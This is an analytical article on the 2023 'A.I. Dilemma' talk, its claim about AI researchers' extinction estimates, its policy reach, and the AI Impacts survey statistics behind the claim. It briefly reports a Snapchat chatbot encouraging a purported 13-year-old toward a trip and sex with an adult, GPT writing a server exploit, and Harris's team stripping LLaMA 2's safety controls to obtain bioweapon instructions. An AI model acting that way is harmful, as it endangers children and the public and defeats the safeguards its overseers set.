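# The 2023 "A.I. Dilemma" Talk and Its Claim That Half of AI Researchers See a 10 Percent Chance of Extinction

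## The talk and its claim about AI researchers

"The A.I. Dilemma" is a talk about the risks of artificial intelligence that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Raskin, an interface designer, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that wants technology companies to design products in their users' interests. Both had appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about the harms of social media. In the talk they extended the film's argument to AI systems that had recently been released to the public, especially ChatGPT.

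Early in the talk, Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent or greater chance that humans will go extinct because we can't control AI. This ten percent claim comes from a real survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2022. Judging whether Harris described the survey correctly is harder than it looks, because "half", "AI researchers" and "go extinct" each leave out details, and some people who tried to correct the claim made mistakes of their own.

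### The occasion

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, introduced the speakers. The notes to the Center for Humane Technology's YouTube video, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), describe a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers with influence over large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Harris and Raskin had practised on similar audiences. According to the podcast version, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), they had turned the worries of people inside AI laboratories into slides and shown the slides to heads of institutions and large media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Harris compared his position to getting a phone call from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944, with Oppenheimer standing for the many people in the industry who had asked the pair for help from outside.

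The podcast came out on 24 March, and both YouTube and the Center for Humane Technology's *Press & Media* list date the video 5 April. The Center's newsletter post about the video, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), is dated 9 March, the day of the talk. The text can hardly be that old, because it mentions that the talk came before the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was five days after that date.

### The argument

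The speakers started from three "rules of technology": whoever invents a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities; if the technology confers power, it starts a race; and if nobody coordinates, the race ends in tragedy. One of Raskin's legal examples of the first rule was the right to privacy. He said nobody needed one until cameras were mass-produced, and the American jurist Louis Brandeis then had to invent it more or less from scratch.

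Harris applied the rules first to social media, which he called humanity's "first contact" with AI. The AI was the recommendation software that predicts which video or post will keep a person scrolling. Its engineers only wanted engagement, but Harris said this fairly simple technology was enough to cause addiction, polarisation, shortened attention spans and a breakdown of democracy. By the time people understood this, elections, journalism and teenagers' social lives all depended on the platforms, which made them very hard to regulate. Harris called this entanglement. Much of the talk's urgency comes from this argument, since the speakers wanted society to deal with the next technology before it became entangled too.

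That next technology is generative AI, the "second contact". Raskin traced it to the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017 that lets engineers treat nearly anything as a language. They can split an image, a sound, a brain scan or a strand of DNA into pieces and train a model to predict the missing ones. Fields with separate textbooks merged, so an advance in one became an advance in all. The pair named the resulting systems "Gollem-class AIs", partly from the initials of "generative large language multi-modal model" and partly after the golem of Jewish folklore, a clay figure that comes to life. Harris added that he meant only that the systems acquired abilities nobody had built in, not that they had minds or goals of their own.

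A series of demonstrations followed. Researchers had put people in an fMRI machine, which tracks blood flow in the brain, shown them pictures, and trained a model to reconstruct the pictures from the scans alone. Another group trained a system on camera images and Wi-Fi signals from the same room, then took the camera away. The system could still count the people and work out their postures from the radio signals. Raskin had pasted code from an email server into GPT and got back a working program to exploit the server's weaknesses. Voice cloning needed only three seconds of recorded speech, and Raskin imagined a caller using a child's cloned voice to ask a parent for a social security number.

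Some of the talk's conclusions went well beyond what its demonstrations supported. Raskin said that all content-based verification would break that year and that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that whoever had the most computing power would win from then on, perhaps with humans as figureheads. Voice cloning is reasonable evidence that banks should stop trusting voices, but weak evidence for his prediction about elections.

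In The Singju Post's transcript, the talk then turns to what AI researchers call emergent abilities, skills that appear as a model grows although nobody trained it for them. Raskin's examples were models that fail at arithmetic as they grow and then, at some size, succeed, and a model trained to answer questions only in English that began answering them in Persian. He put GPT's theory of mind, the ability to model what somebody else is thinking, at the level of a four-year-old in 2020 and almost a nine-year-old by November 2022, and said that researchers had noticed only the month before the talk. He also described models that generate their own training data, and said that "nukes don't make stronger nukes" while AI makes stronger AI. Even professional forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress. In 2021 they expected AI to reach 52 percent on a test of competition mathematics within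 four years, but it passed 50 percent in less than one. The talk's conclusion from these examples was that companies were shipping products without knowing what those products could do.

The talk also argued that companies were releasing these systems quickly. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, and ChatGPT took two months. Microsoft was building a chatbot into the Windows 11 taskbar. Snapchat had pinned one to the top of its users' chat lists, and Raskin had tested it that same day while posing as a 13-year-old about to go on a trip with someone 18 years older. The chatbot said the trip sounded like fun and, when he asked about having sex for the first time, suggested candles and music. Of the talk's examples, this one probably supports its conclusion most directly.

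Harris asked companies to slow the public deployment of large language models, and said explicitly that he did not want to stop research or stop anyone from building AI. He argued that regulators should presume a new system unsafe until its makers show otherwise, as they do with drugs and aeroplanes. Raskin relayed two further proposals. One was "know your customer" rules, which would require a company to know whom it is giving a model to. The other was liability for the damage if a model leaks, as Facebook's had done within days of its release earlier that year. To the objection that the United States would then lose to China, the speakers replied that reckless deployment weakens a democracy from inside, that the Chinese government itself distrusted chatbots it could not censor, and that Chinese developers made progress by copying open American models.

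The speakers also wanted a televised discussion among the heads of the laboratories, safety experts and civic groups. Their model was the panel that followed *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which Harris credited with helping Americans and Russians reach a shared understanding of what such a war would mean. *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, a hostile commentary published in The Connector in April 2023, argues that this was naive, because a mass movement for a nuclear freeze had brought a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982, before the film came out, and the panel consisted largely of the officials and commentators who had defended the arms race. The chronology supports this criticism, which weakens the speakers' theory of how public opinion moves but does not affect their proposals about deployment and liability.

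### The ten percent claim

Harris introduced the claim as "a stat that took me by surprise" and as the reason for his concern about how companies were releasing these systems. He said that "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance that humans go ..." He immediately repeated the claim in a shorter form that didn't mention extinction.

The claim comes just before the fifth minute of the video, according to chapter times that a viewer posted under it. A transcript of the Center for Humane Technology's *The Ai Dilemma* that starts from the opening seconds shows that the editors also put the claim in a teaser before Wozniak's introduction. Harris returned to it around the fiftieth minute. The podcast page lists it first among the "major takeaways", in nearly the same words and with no mention of a survey.

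Harris then asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half of the engineers who make it told them there was a 10 percent chance that everybody goes down. He said companies were "rapidly onboarding people onto this plane". The comparison came up again with the claim near the end of the talk, and once more when he objected to "five people at five companies" deciding for everyone. Whether a survey answer about the future of AI is comparable to an engineer's estimate about an aircraft is a separate question.

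Neither speaker named the source aloud, but the video's description lists the "2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI" as its first citation, with a link to AI Impacts. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, had published a summary of the results, Grace (2022), the previous August. The Center cited the survey as a whole and did not specify which of its several questions about outcomes of this kind it had used.

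The number that opens the talk's argument is about human extinction from loss of control of AI, which fits poorly with what the speakers said later. About eight minutes after citing it, Harris told the audience that the subject was not "the AGI apocalypse" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a human in every area). Raskin explained that the phrase meant an AI becoming smarter than people, starting to improve itself, and then carrying out some request in a way that kills everyone. He called that a "significant and real concern" but said they were not there to discuss it. Much later, Harris again listed it among the things they had not been talking about. Raskin's scenario is only one way to lose control of AI, but the talk gives no other account of how losing control would kill everyone. The nerve gas and bioweapons it mentions are cases of people misusing AI.

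The figure lends the talk authority. Harris and Raskin are not AI researchers, and citing a number from people who are makes it much harder to dismiss them as outsiders. It also raises the stakes before the audience has heard an argument. The Connector called it the "most dire-sounding factoid" of the whole performance, and that description is hard to dispute.

The figure came up again when Harris was going through reassurances one by one: that the companies are going slowly, that there are plenty of safety researchers (he said people building AI outnumber them thirty to one), and that the smartest people in AI safety believe there is a way to do it safely. He used the ten percent claim to rebut the last one, but it does so poorly. AI Impacts had contacted people who published at two general machine-learning conferences, so the figure is weak evidence of what safety specialists believe. It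 also doesn't contradict the reassurance, because someone who gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe can believe that a safe way exists and worry that nobody will take it.

Most of the talk would stand without the ten percent figure. The social media history, the cloned voices, the Snapchat conversation and the speed of release do not depend on the survey, and they support the talk's remedy better than the figure does. If the danger is that humans lose control of an advanced system, it is odd to keep that system from the public while its makers continue their work, yet Harris told the laboratories, "You can still do your research as fast as possible." He could reply that the race for customers drives the research, so slower releases would take some of the pressure off both. Even so, slower deployment, customer checks and liability are answers to scams, leaks and unsafe products. Without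 the figure, the talk would be a case for product regulation, smaller in scale and without the aeroplane comparison.

### Median, response rate and non-response bias

The "half" in the claim comes from a median, which is the middle answer when all the answers to a question are put in order. If five researchers give the chance of some disaster as 0, 1, 10, 20 and 60 percent, the median is 10 percent. At least half of them (three of the five) answered 10 percent or more, so Harris's "10% or greater" is a fair way to describe a median of 10 percent. But three of the five also answered 10 percent *or less*, and a speaker who wanted to calm the audience could cite that instead. The average in this example is about 18 percent, higher than the median because the single answer of 60 pulls it up.

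The 2022 survey's response rate, the share of invited people who took it, was about 17 percent. A low rate doesn't by itself make a survey worthless, though people often assume it does. The larger concern is non-response bias, the error that arises when the people who don't answer think differently from those who do. For example, in a group of 1,000 researchers, half of them worried about AI, if 30 percent of the worried and 10 percent of the unworried reply, three quarters of the 200 answers come from worried people, far more than their actual share. If 5 percent of each group reply, there are only 50 answers, but they split evenly, so the survey is more accurate despite its lower response rate.

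Pollsters have found much the same in practice. In *Response Rates* (2022), the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) reports that some of the least biased results have come from surveys with less than ideal response rates, and that experts disagree about why lower response rates do not always bring more bias. It advises readers to look for other signs of quality, such as direct checks for bias and agreement with other research.

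In *FAQ*, a 2025 post about her group's surveys, Grace distinguishes unit non-response, where a person never takes the survey, from item non-response, where a person takes it but skips a question. AI Impacts shows most of its questions to only some participants, chosen at random by a computer, so that it can fit more questions in. This is neither kind of non-response, so a question with comparatively few answers is not necessarily one that other participants refused to answer.

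## How the talk reached lawmakers and officials

Harris and Raskin already knew people in government when they gave the talk. In The Singju Post's transcript, Wozniak introduces them as advisers to heads of state, members of Congress and national security leaders, and says that *The Social Dilemma* reached 100 million people in 190 countries. They had also taken their slides to Washington before the San Francisco event. This makes the talk's own effect hard to isolate. An official who invited Harris to a meeting in the summer of 2023 may have admired the talk or known him for years as a critic of social media.

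The talk spread quickly. A week after the podcast version came out, Boing Boing (2023) recommended it as a "reality check". The blog found many moments alarmist, but didn't think that was wrong, and warned that some of the material was already out of date. Harris and Raskin repeated the talk at Summit at Sea, a conference on a cruise ship, and at the Aspen Ideas Festival. The best evidence that it had reached Congress is a tweet about chemistry, posted two days after the podcast came out.

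### Senator Murphy and the chemistry claim

On 26 March 2023, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, tweeted that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry." He wrote that nobody had built the knowledge into the model or programmed it to learn, and that it had decided to teach itself and then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked. He ended with "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Gizmodo (2023) printed the tweet in full.

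The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* cited an unnamed source "with close knowledge of the situation" who traced the tweet to a presentation by Harris and Raskin. This is only one anonymous source, but the tweet's wording supports the account. Harris had told the San Francisco audience that the new models "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and that people had discovered this only the week before. He said ChatGPT was now better at research chemistry than many AIs trained specifically for it, and that anyone who wanted to make nerve gas with supplies from Home Depot hardware stores could now get help from a product with over 100 million users. The YouTube video did not go up until April, so if the source is right, Murphy heard the argument on the podcast or at a private showing.

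Murphy changed Harris's claim. Harris had said he was not suggesting that the AI had a mind or goals, but Murphy tweeted that ChatGPT "decided" to learn. Harris had also blamed the companies for releasing products with an ability they didn't know about. Murphy described the chatbot as handing out the knowledge and didn't mention the company that released it. That was a serious omission, because the talk's main complaint was about how companies release their products.

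The talk's own version was shaky too, and neither speaker named a study. The most likely source is *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?*, a preprint from February 2023, because it fits the date and the comparison with specialised systems. Its experiments tested whether GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, could predict things like the properties of molecules and materials and the yields of chemical reactions. GPT-3 did about as well as dedicated machine-learning models, sometimes better, and its advantage was largest when there were few examples to learn from. It could also work in reverse, proposing a molecule with a desired property.

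If this study was the source, the talk misdescribed it. In the journal version, *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*, Jablonka and colleagues call their system a "fine-tuned version of GPT-3", meaning that they trained a finished model further on examples of the chemistry tasks. The preprint's summary speaks of "simply prompting" the model with chemical questions, so a quick reader could conclude that the model could answer them without further training. The model was also not ChatGPT, and predicting the yield of a reaction is very different from giving a layman a recipe for nerve gas. A later review, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), credits the work with showing that a fine-tuned GPT-3 can match or surpass specialised models. It also reports that fine-tuned models did worse than a random baseline when trained on only 15 data points.

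Researchers answered Murphy within hours. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, called the description "dangerously misinformed" and added, "Every sentence is incorrect." She explained to The Daily Beast that people train ChatGPT on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. It doesn't teach itself or decide anything. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, asked Murphy not to spread misinformation, saying the hype was hard enough to counter without politicians joining in.

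The critics were plainly right about "decided", but "every sentence" is an overstatement. Nobody at OpenAI wrote a chemistry program. Whatever chemistry the model knew came from the text it was trained on, which is compatible with Harris's point that developers discover some abilities only after release. The Daily Beast overcorrected when it likened ChatGPT to the predictive text on a phone and said it could not teach itself "really anything at all". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Gizmodo that these systems mimic human communication and do not understand language, "much less reason", a claim that later models have made hard to defend.

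The critics' demands of Congress were closer to the talk's proposals than their dispute suggests. Bender called for rules on data collection, automated decisions and accountability for chatbot output. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, worried about dependence on a few firms, as Harris did. The critics objected to the talk's order of priorities. They thought stories about self-taught machines would distract lawmakers from harms that were already happening, and Bender suspected that OpenAI preferred lawmakers to be distracted.

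Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, advised the Biden White House on AI in 2021 and 2022 and helped write its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles. In an interview with VentureBeat, he called Murphy's tweets fear-mongering and described the messages reaching people in power as disinformation and "an organized campaign". He said he didn't know who was behind it, but mentioned a "show-and-tell in D.C. and San Francisco with deep fakes", which sounds a lot like the Center's briefings. He believed Murphy himself was "genuinely concerned". As an example of a real AI problem, he said Black taxpayers were being audited at three times the rate of white taxpayers.

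The word "campaign" is fair if Venkatasubramanian did mean the Center, which is open about its briefings. "Disinformation" is a stronger charge because it implies that the people behind the message knew it was false. He offered no evidence of that, and garbling a chemistry paper looks more like carelessness.

Several hours later, Murphy wrote that it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech" but that he was "pretty sure" he had the premise right. He then restated the premise as the danger of outsourcing so many human functions to AI, a different claim from the one about chemistry and much easier to defend. Gizmodo took the reply as shrugging off the criticism, while The Daily Beast thought it seemed to imply that he might have been mistaken. Meredith Broussard, a journalism professor at New York University, was kinder than most and told Gizmodo that Murphy was a lawmaker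 "learning in public".

Murphy continued to address AI, and in June 2025 he published an essay calling it a "fraud" to say that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China (Axios, 2025). Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, quotes the essay's charge that companies were racing to deploy "consumer-facing, job-killing AGI". Murphy has also acknowledged that AI has "enormous practical upsides", including faster medical advances and cheaper production, according to Capitol Releases. In a transcript from the Office of Senator Chris Murphy, he asks whether AI should need expert approval before it is used in classrooms, since teachers need a licence. He also backed a bill to repeal President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which is meant to stop states from regulating AI (Office of Senator Chris Murphy).

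Some of this resembles the talk, particularly the race to deploy and the idea of approval before release. But his 2025 case rests on jobs and corporate profits, concerns a senator could have reached without Harris and Raskin. By then he had improved his argument by dropping the claim that an AI had taught itself chemistry.

### The White House

Harris met President Biden on 20 June 2023 at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco. *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023* (Gangitano, 2023) lists Harris, but not Raskin, among eight outside experts. The others included Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against bias in AI; the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li; and Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Governor Gavin Newsom of California and Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, also attended.

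Reporters left the room at 1:17 pm and Biden's motorcade left the hotel at 2:50, so the private discussion lasted about an hour and a half at most. If the eight had split all of that time equally, each would have had under twelve minutes. Harris told NPR (2023) that the group was "quite a diverse set of stakeholders", including people who worked on fairness and discrimination, so Biden heard both the talk's side of the argument and its critics' side in the same meeting.

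The White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023), a collection of press coverage, reports that Biden said in his opening remarks, before the experts had spoken, that social media had already shown what harm powerful technology can do without safeguards. That comment could have come from the talk. In the same collection, CNBC reports that many people in Washington wanted to avoid repeating their early failure to regulate social media. Harris had helped popularize that view, at least through *The Social Dilemma*, but by June 2023 it was widely held.

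On 30 October Biden signed an executive order on AI that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*). It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for making AI tools safe before public release, and directed the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling AI-generated content. The safety standards come closest to what Harris had asked for, though they are much milder than the drug-style approval he wanted.

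Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, described voice cloning much as the talk had, but he could have learned about it almost anywhere. He told Boak and O'Brien that the president had seen and heard voice cloning, "which can take three seconds of your voice" and produce a whole fake conversation. Biden wanted to protect older Americans from calls in which a scammer imitates a relative. The talk had also mentioned three seconds and described nearly the same scam. When Raskin gave that example, the technology had already been public for about three months, and he said that real scammers had started using it within a week of the speakers' thinking up the example.

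The list of other influences on the order is long:

- Prabhakar took a laptop into the Oval Office one day in March 2023 to show Biden where the technology was going, according to Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*.
- The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft came to the White House on 4 May, and the White House (2023) readout puts Reed in the room.
- Former President Barack Obama helped draft the policy, aides told Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*.
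- Labour and civil rights groups pressed for their own concerns, and Biden's science council and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, by Boak and O'Brien's account.
- Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, and Reed said it gave him more to worry about.

The timing is also evidence against a large role for the June meeting. Biden opened it by listing the advisers and company heads he had already consulted that year (*Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). CNN reported the same day that officials were already laying the groundwork for executive orders. Harris spoke while the policy was being prepared and could have had a small effect on it, but the order's main provisions can be explained without his influence.

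### The Senate forums

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of his AI Insight Forums, closed meetings where outside guests briefed senators. The Center for Humane Technology says Harris and Raskin were invited speakers, along with Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. According to Schumer, more than two thirds of the Senate attended.

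Harris made a new claim at the meeting, that his team had spent $800 and a few hours stripping the safety controls from LLaMA 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and that it had then given instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone can find such information on the internet. A Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald attributes the exchange to two anonymous people familiar with the meeting. Harris said in a statement that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'"

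This was clearly better advocacy than the chemistry claim. Harris named the model and the cost, and Zuckerberg, who was responsible for the model, was there to answer. Zuckerberg's reply is reasonable, but it depends on whether the model helped an amateur more than a search engine would have, and neither man made that comparison. In the Center's podcast about the day, Harris said that GPT-3 couldn't find security vulnerabilities in code. The Center had to correct this because GPT-3 could, which fits Raskin's email-server demonstration in March.

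Outside the meeting, Harris repeated the talk's third rule almost word for word, warning that the race would "end in tragedy" if Washington did not act, according to Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*. He came away "hopeful" and said lawmakers were willing to "tear up the playbook". Others saw less progress. When Schumer asked whether government should intervene in AI, every guest raised a hand, including Musk and Zuckerberg, so their agreement is not evidence of Harris's persuasiveness. There was little agreement on how to intervene. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, used her time to shift the discussion from machines that work too well to machines that fail in ordinary use.

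Lawmakers also heard from many people besides Harris and Raskin. Schumer hosted 165 guests at nine sessions between September and December, according to Fortune (2023), and afterward he still called comprehensive legislation "exceedingly ambitious". Harris had asked for something that would match the speed of the technology. The forums led to a roadmap in May 2024, in which the Senate AI Working Group hoped to "stimulate momentum" for bipartisan bills and encouraged committees to work together.

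### Newsom and *The AI Doc*

Newsom sat next to Biden at the June 2023 meeting, and that September he issued an executive order on generative AI. The timing alone doesn't show that the talk led to the order, because Newsom had plenty of other reasons to act. He had heard seven other experts at the same meeting, two of them from Stanford, and he governs the state where many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters.

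The connection with Newsom lasted. By 2026 Harris and Raskin were promoting *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary featuring them both, and Newsom had interviewed them on his podcast, *This is Gavin Newsom*. The episode, "Can Artificial Intelligence Be Controlled?", runs for well over an hour and has a chapter called "What Should California Do?" Its description says that the conversation about AI should cover more than the risks, a softer pitch than the one in 2023. Few advocates get that much of a governor's time, but podcast hosts choose guests for many reasons, and the interview doesn't show that Harris and Raskin changed Newsom's policies.

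### Access and influence

Murphy's tweet is the only one of these episodes that somebody close to events attributes to the talk, and in it Murphy repeated a mistake. Showing that the talk influenced the executive orders or the Senate roadmap would take comparable evidence, such as an official who credits the talk or a provision that is hard to trace to anyone else. Taking part in the discussions is weaker evidence, because Buolamwini and Raji also took part and argued for different priorities.

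The ten percent claim also figures little in this coverage. Gizmodo and The Daily Beast don't mention it in their accounts of Murphy's tweet, and neither does the Press Herald in its long report on the Senate forum. Politicians repeated the concrete parts of the talk, such as the chemistry and perhaps the cloned voice. Harris may well have cited the survey behind closed doors, but its public mentions were mostly in newspapers and magazines.

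## The 2022 survey behind the claim

AI Impacts collected the answers behind the ten percent claim between 12 June and 3 August 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the figure can't be a reaction to the product that most worried Harris and Raskin. According to AI Impacts' results page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the survey as a repeat of one from 2016. They kept almost all of the old questions and added a few, including the one Harris cited.

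Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and AI Impacts started with everyone who had published in 2021 at two of the most prestigious, NeurIPS and ICML. Another team wanted to survey the same people, so each author was randomly assigned to one of the two surveys. AI Impacts then searched for email addresses and wrote to about 4,271 people. Of these, 738 answered at least part of the questionnaire, which gives the response rate of 17 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports that only 536 finished it.

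### Why only 162 people answered

The complete questionnaire would have taken far longer than the 15 minutes that AI Impacts told participants to expect. The copy exported from the survey software runs to 42 pages, with questions about when machines will fold laundry, write a bestselling novel or prove publishable theorems. Each participant got only a random selection of the questions, so one group saw the control question and another saw the general extinction question. The first group gave 162 answers and the second gave 149.

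The small number of answers, 162, is therefore less of a problem than it seems. Most of the other 576 participants never saw the question about control. The 162 who answered it should resemble those who didn't see it, apart from chance differences, which matter more in a small group.

The results page gives medians for both extinction questions but not how many people answered each. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues printed those numbers under the charts in their analysis of the data, which appeared in October 2025, two and a half years after the talk. A determined listener could have found the number sooner, because AI Impacts put the anonymised answers online in August 2022. But someone who only followed the link under the video and read the summary would have seen "738 responses" and might easily have assumed that all 738 had answered the question Harris was describing.

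The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. In the exported questionnaire, the extinction questions come near the end, after a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why a very capable AI might do great harm while carrying out its task. Anyone who had just read that passage would have had reasons for worry fresh in mind. But the export doesn't show which path each participant took through the survey, and because of random selection, some people who answered an extinction question may never have seen Russell's argument.

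### The three questions

The control question was, "What probability do you put on human inability to control future advanced ..." Participants typed a percentage into an empty box. The median of the 162 answers was 10 percent.

The general extinction question has the same wording, except that "future AI advances" replaces the words about human inability to control AI. It covers every way AI could lead to that outcome, including deliberate misuse. The median of the 149 answers was 5 percent, which is oddly lower than the median for the control question, since a broad danger must be at least as likely as any narrower danger it includes. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022) called the control result "weirdly more" than the general one and suggested that the difference might just come from different people answering the two questions.

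Grace added both questions because she had come to think the older question about overall impact was ambiguous. The older question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told participants to assume that such machines will exist at some point, asked how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run", and had them divide 100 percent among five outcomes. This question was in every participant's survey, and 559 people answered it. Most of the rest had presumably quit the survey before reaching it.

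| Outcome in the overall-impact question, 2022 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 24% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 14% |

The means add up to 99 percent because of rounding, but the medians add up to only 60 percent because AI Impacts took the middle answer for each outcome separately. The researcher who gave the middle answer for "extremely bad" may not be the one who gave it for "on balance good", so the medians don't describe one typical researcher's view of the future.

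The mean for the extremely bad outcome is 14 percent, nearly three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. The extremely good outcome has the same pattern and a higher mean of 24 percent. A speaker could use the same survey to reassure an audience that AI researchers, on average, think an extremely good future is considerably more likely than an extremely bad one. That statement would be as accurate and as incomplete as the ten percent claim.

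The Center for Humane Technology used the highest of the three medians. This was defensible because Harris was talking about control, which was the subject of that question. But the general extinction question covers more scenarios, and its median was 5 percent.

### What "half" amounts to

The median of 162 answers is halfway between the 81st and the 82nd, counting up from the lowest. If the median is 10 percent, then either both of those answers are 10, or one is below 10 and the other above, such as 8 and 12. In the first case, the top 82 answers are all 10 or more. In the second, the top 81 are all more than 10. Either way, at least half of the 162 people answered 10 percent or more.

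The "half" in Harris's claim was about 81 people. Most of the other participants were never asked the question, so it would be wrong to divide 81 by all 738 participants and conclude that only 11 percent were this worried.

Another mistake is to read the probability as a share of people, so that "a median of 10 percent" becomes "10 percent of researchers expect extinction". AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warned against making this mistake with the 5 percent median from the overall-impact question. Someone who answers 10 percent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the disaster will not happen. If all 162 people had answered 10 percent, the median would have been the same, but none of them would have expected extinction.

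In the overall-impact question, 9 percent of respondents (about 50 of 559) gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of 50 percent or more, up from 3 percent in 2016. That share is close to 10 percent, so the mistaken version of the claim would sound roughly right to someone who knew this result, but the two figures are different and come from different questions.

### Nearly half of 559

AI Impacts had published a figure that was better supported than the one Harris used and almost as striking. On the overall-impact question, 48 percent of the 559 respondents put at least a 10 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome. More than three times as many people answered this question as answered the control question. Grace included the figure in her first report in August 2022. AI Impacts repeated it on 8 March 2023, the day before the talk, in the post where it warned about medians, writing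 that "Nearly half of people are at ten percent or more".

The question's wording is a weakness because it gives human extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so a respondent could have had something less final in mind. The two new questions had medians of 5 and 10 percent, at least as high as the 5 percent for "extremely bad", and Grace took this as evidence that most respondents had not used that label for "merely disastrous" outcomes. Her inference is reasonable but limited, because different people answered the new questions, and those questions also cover more than extinction.

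Neither Harris's sentence nor any median conveys how much the researchers disagreed on the same question. About 270 of the 559 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, about 140 (a quarter) put it at zero, and the remaining 150 or so were somewhere in between. Each of the five boxes in the exported questionnaire already contains a 0, so some of those zeros may come from people who filled in only the outcomes they cared about. But even if many of them do, plenty of researchers plainly thought the danger remote, and an audience that hears only about the worried half gets a misleading picture of the field.

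These figures also make the gap between a median of 5 percent and a median of 10 look less important. The median of 559 answers is the 280th, so the median for "extremely bad" would have been 10 percent if 280 people had answered 10 or more, and about 268 did. If about a dozen more people had answered 10 instead of something lower, the median would have doubled, although the group's overall opinions would hardly have changed. Grace noticed the same thing about the two extinction questions and wrote that the median was "quite near the divide between 5% and 10%".

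The share of people who gave at least a 10 percent chance is steadier than the median, because a dozen people can move it by only about two percentage points. This is a good reason to cite the 48 percent figure instead of the median, and the figure is also based on more answers.

The median for the extremely bad outcome had also been 5 percent in 2016. In 2019, a separate team, Zhang and colleagues, asked authors from the same two conferences a similarly worded question and got a median of 2 percent. The median was therefore low and fairly stable before the talk, though the number of very worried researchers had grown.

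### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, seven months after the talk and nearly a year after ChatGPT's release. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the questions were the same. AI Impacts again contacted authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and also included authors from three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It had 18,459 working email addresses and got answers from 2,778 people, a response rate of 15 percent. It also added a version of the general extinction question limited to the next 100 years.

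| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control question | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| General extinction question | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| General extinction question, next 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Overall-impact question, extremely bad outcome | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

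Four times as many people answered the control question in the new survey. The median was again 10 percent, and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. A fluke among the first survey's 162 respondents would probably not have repeated. Harris's "half" has better support now than when he said it, at least as a statement about people who take these surveys.

The narrower question, about control, again had the higher median, double that of the general extinction question. But the last column shows that the shares of people who gave at least 10 percent were only four percentage points apart. The medians differ so much because one share happens to be just above half and the other just below.

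The better-supported figure from 2022 was less stable. In the overall-impact question, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, its 2016 level. The new venues probably don't explain the drop, because Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. People may have become less pessimistic, though that would be a little surprising after the year in which chatbots became famous and well-known researchers signed public warnings. It may also matter that 97 percent of participants answered this question in 2023, compared with 76 percent in 2022. That makes the 2023 figure more reliable, and the claim of "nearly half" is out of date if it rests on this question.

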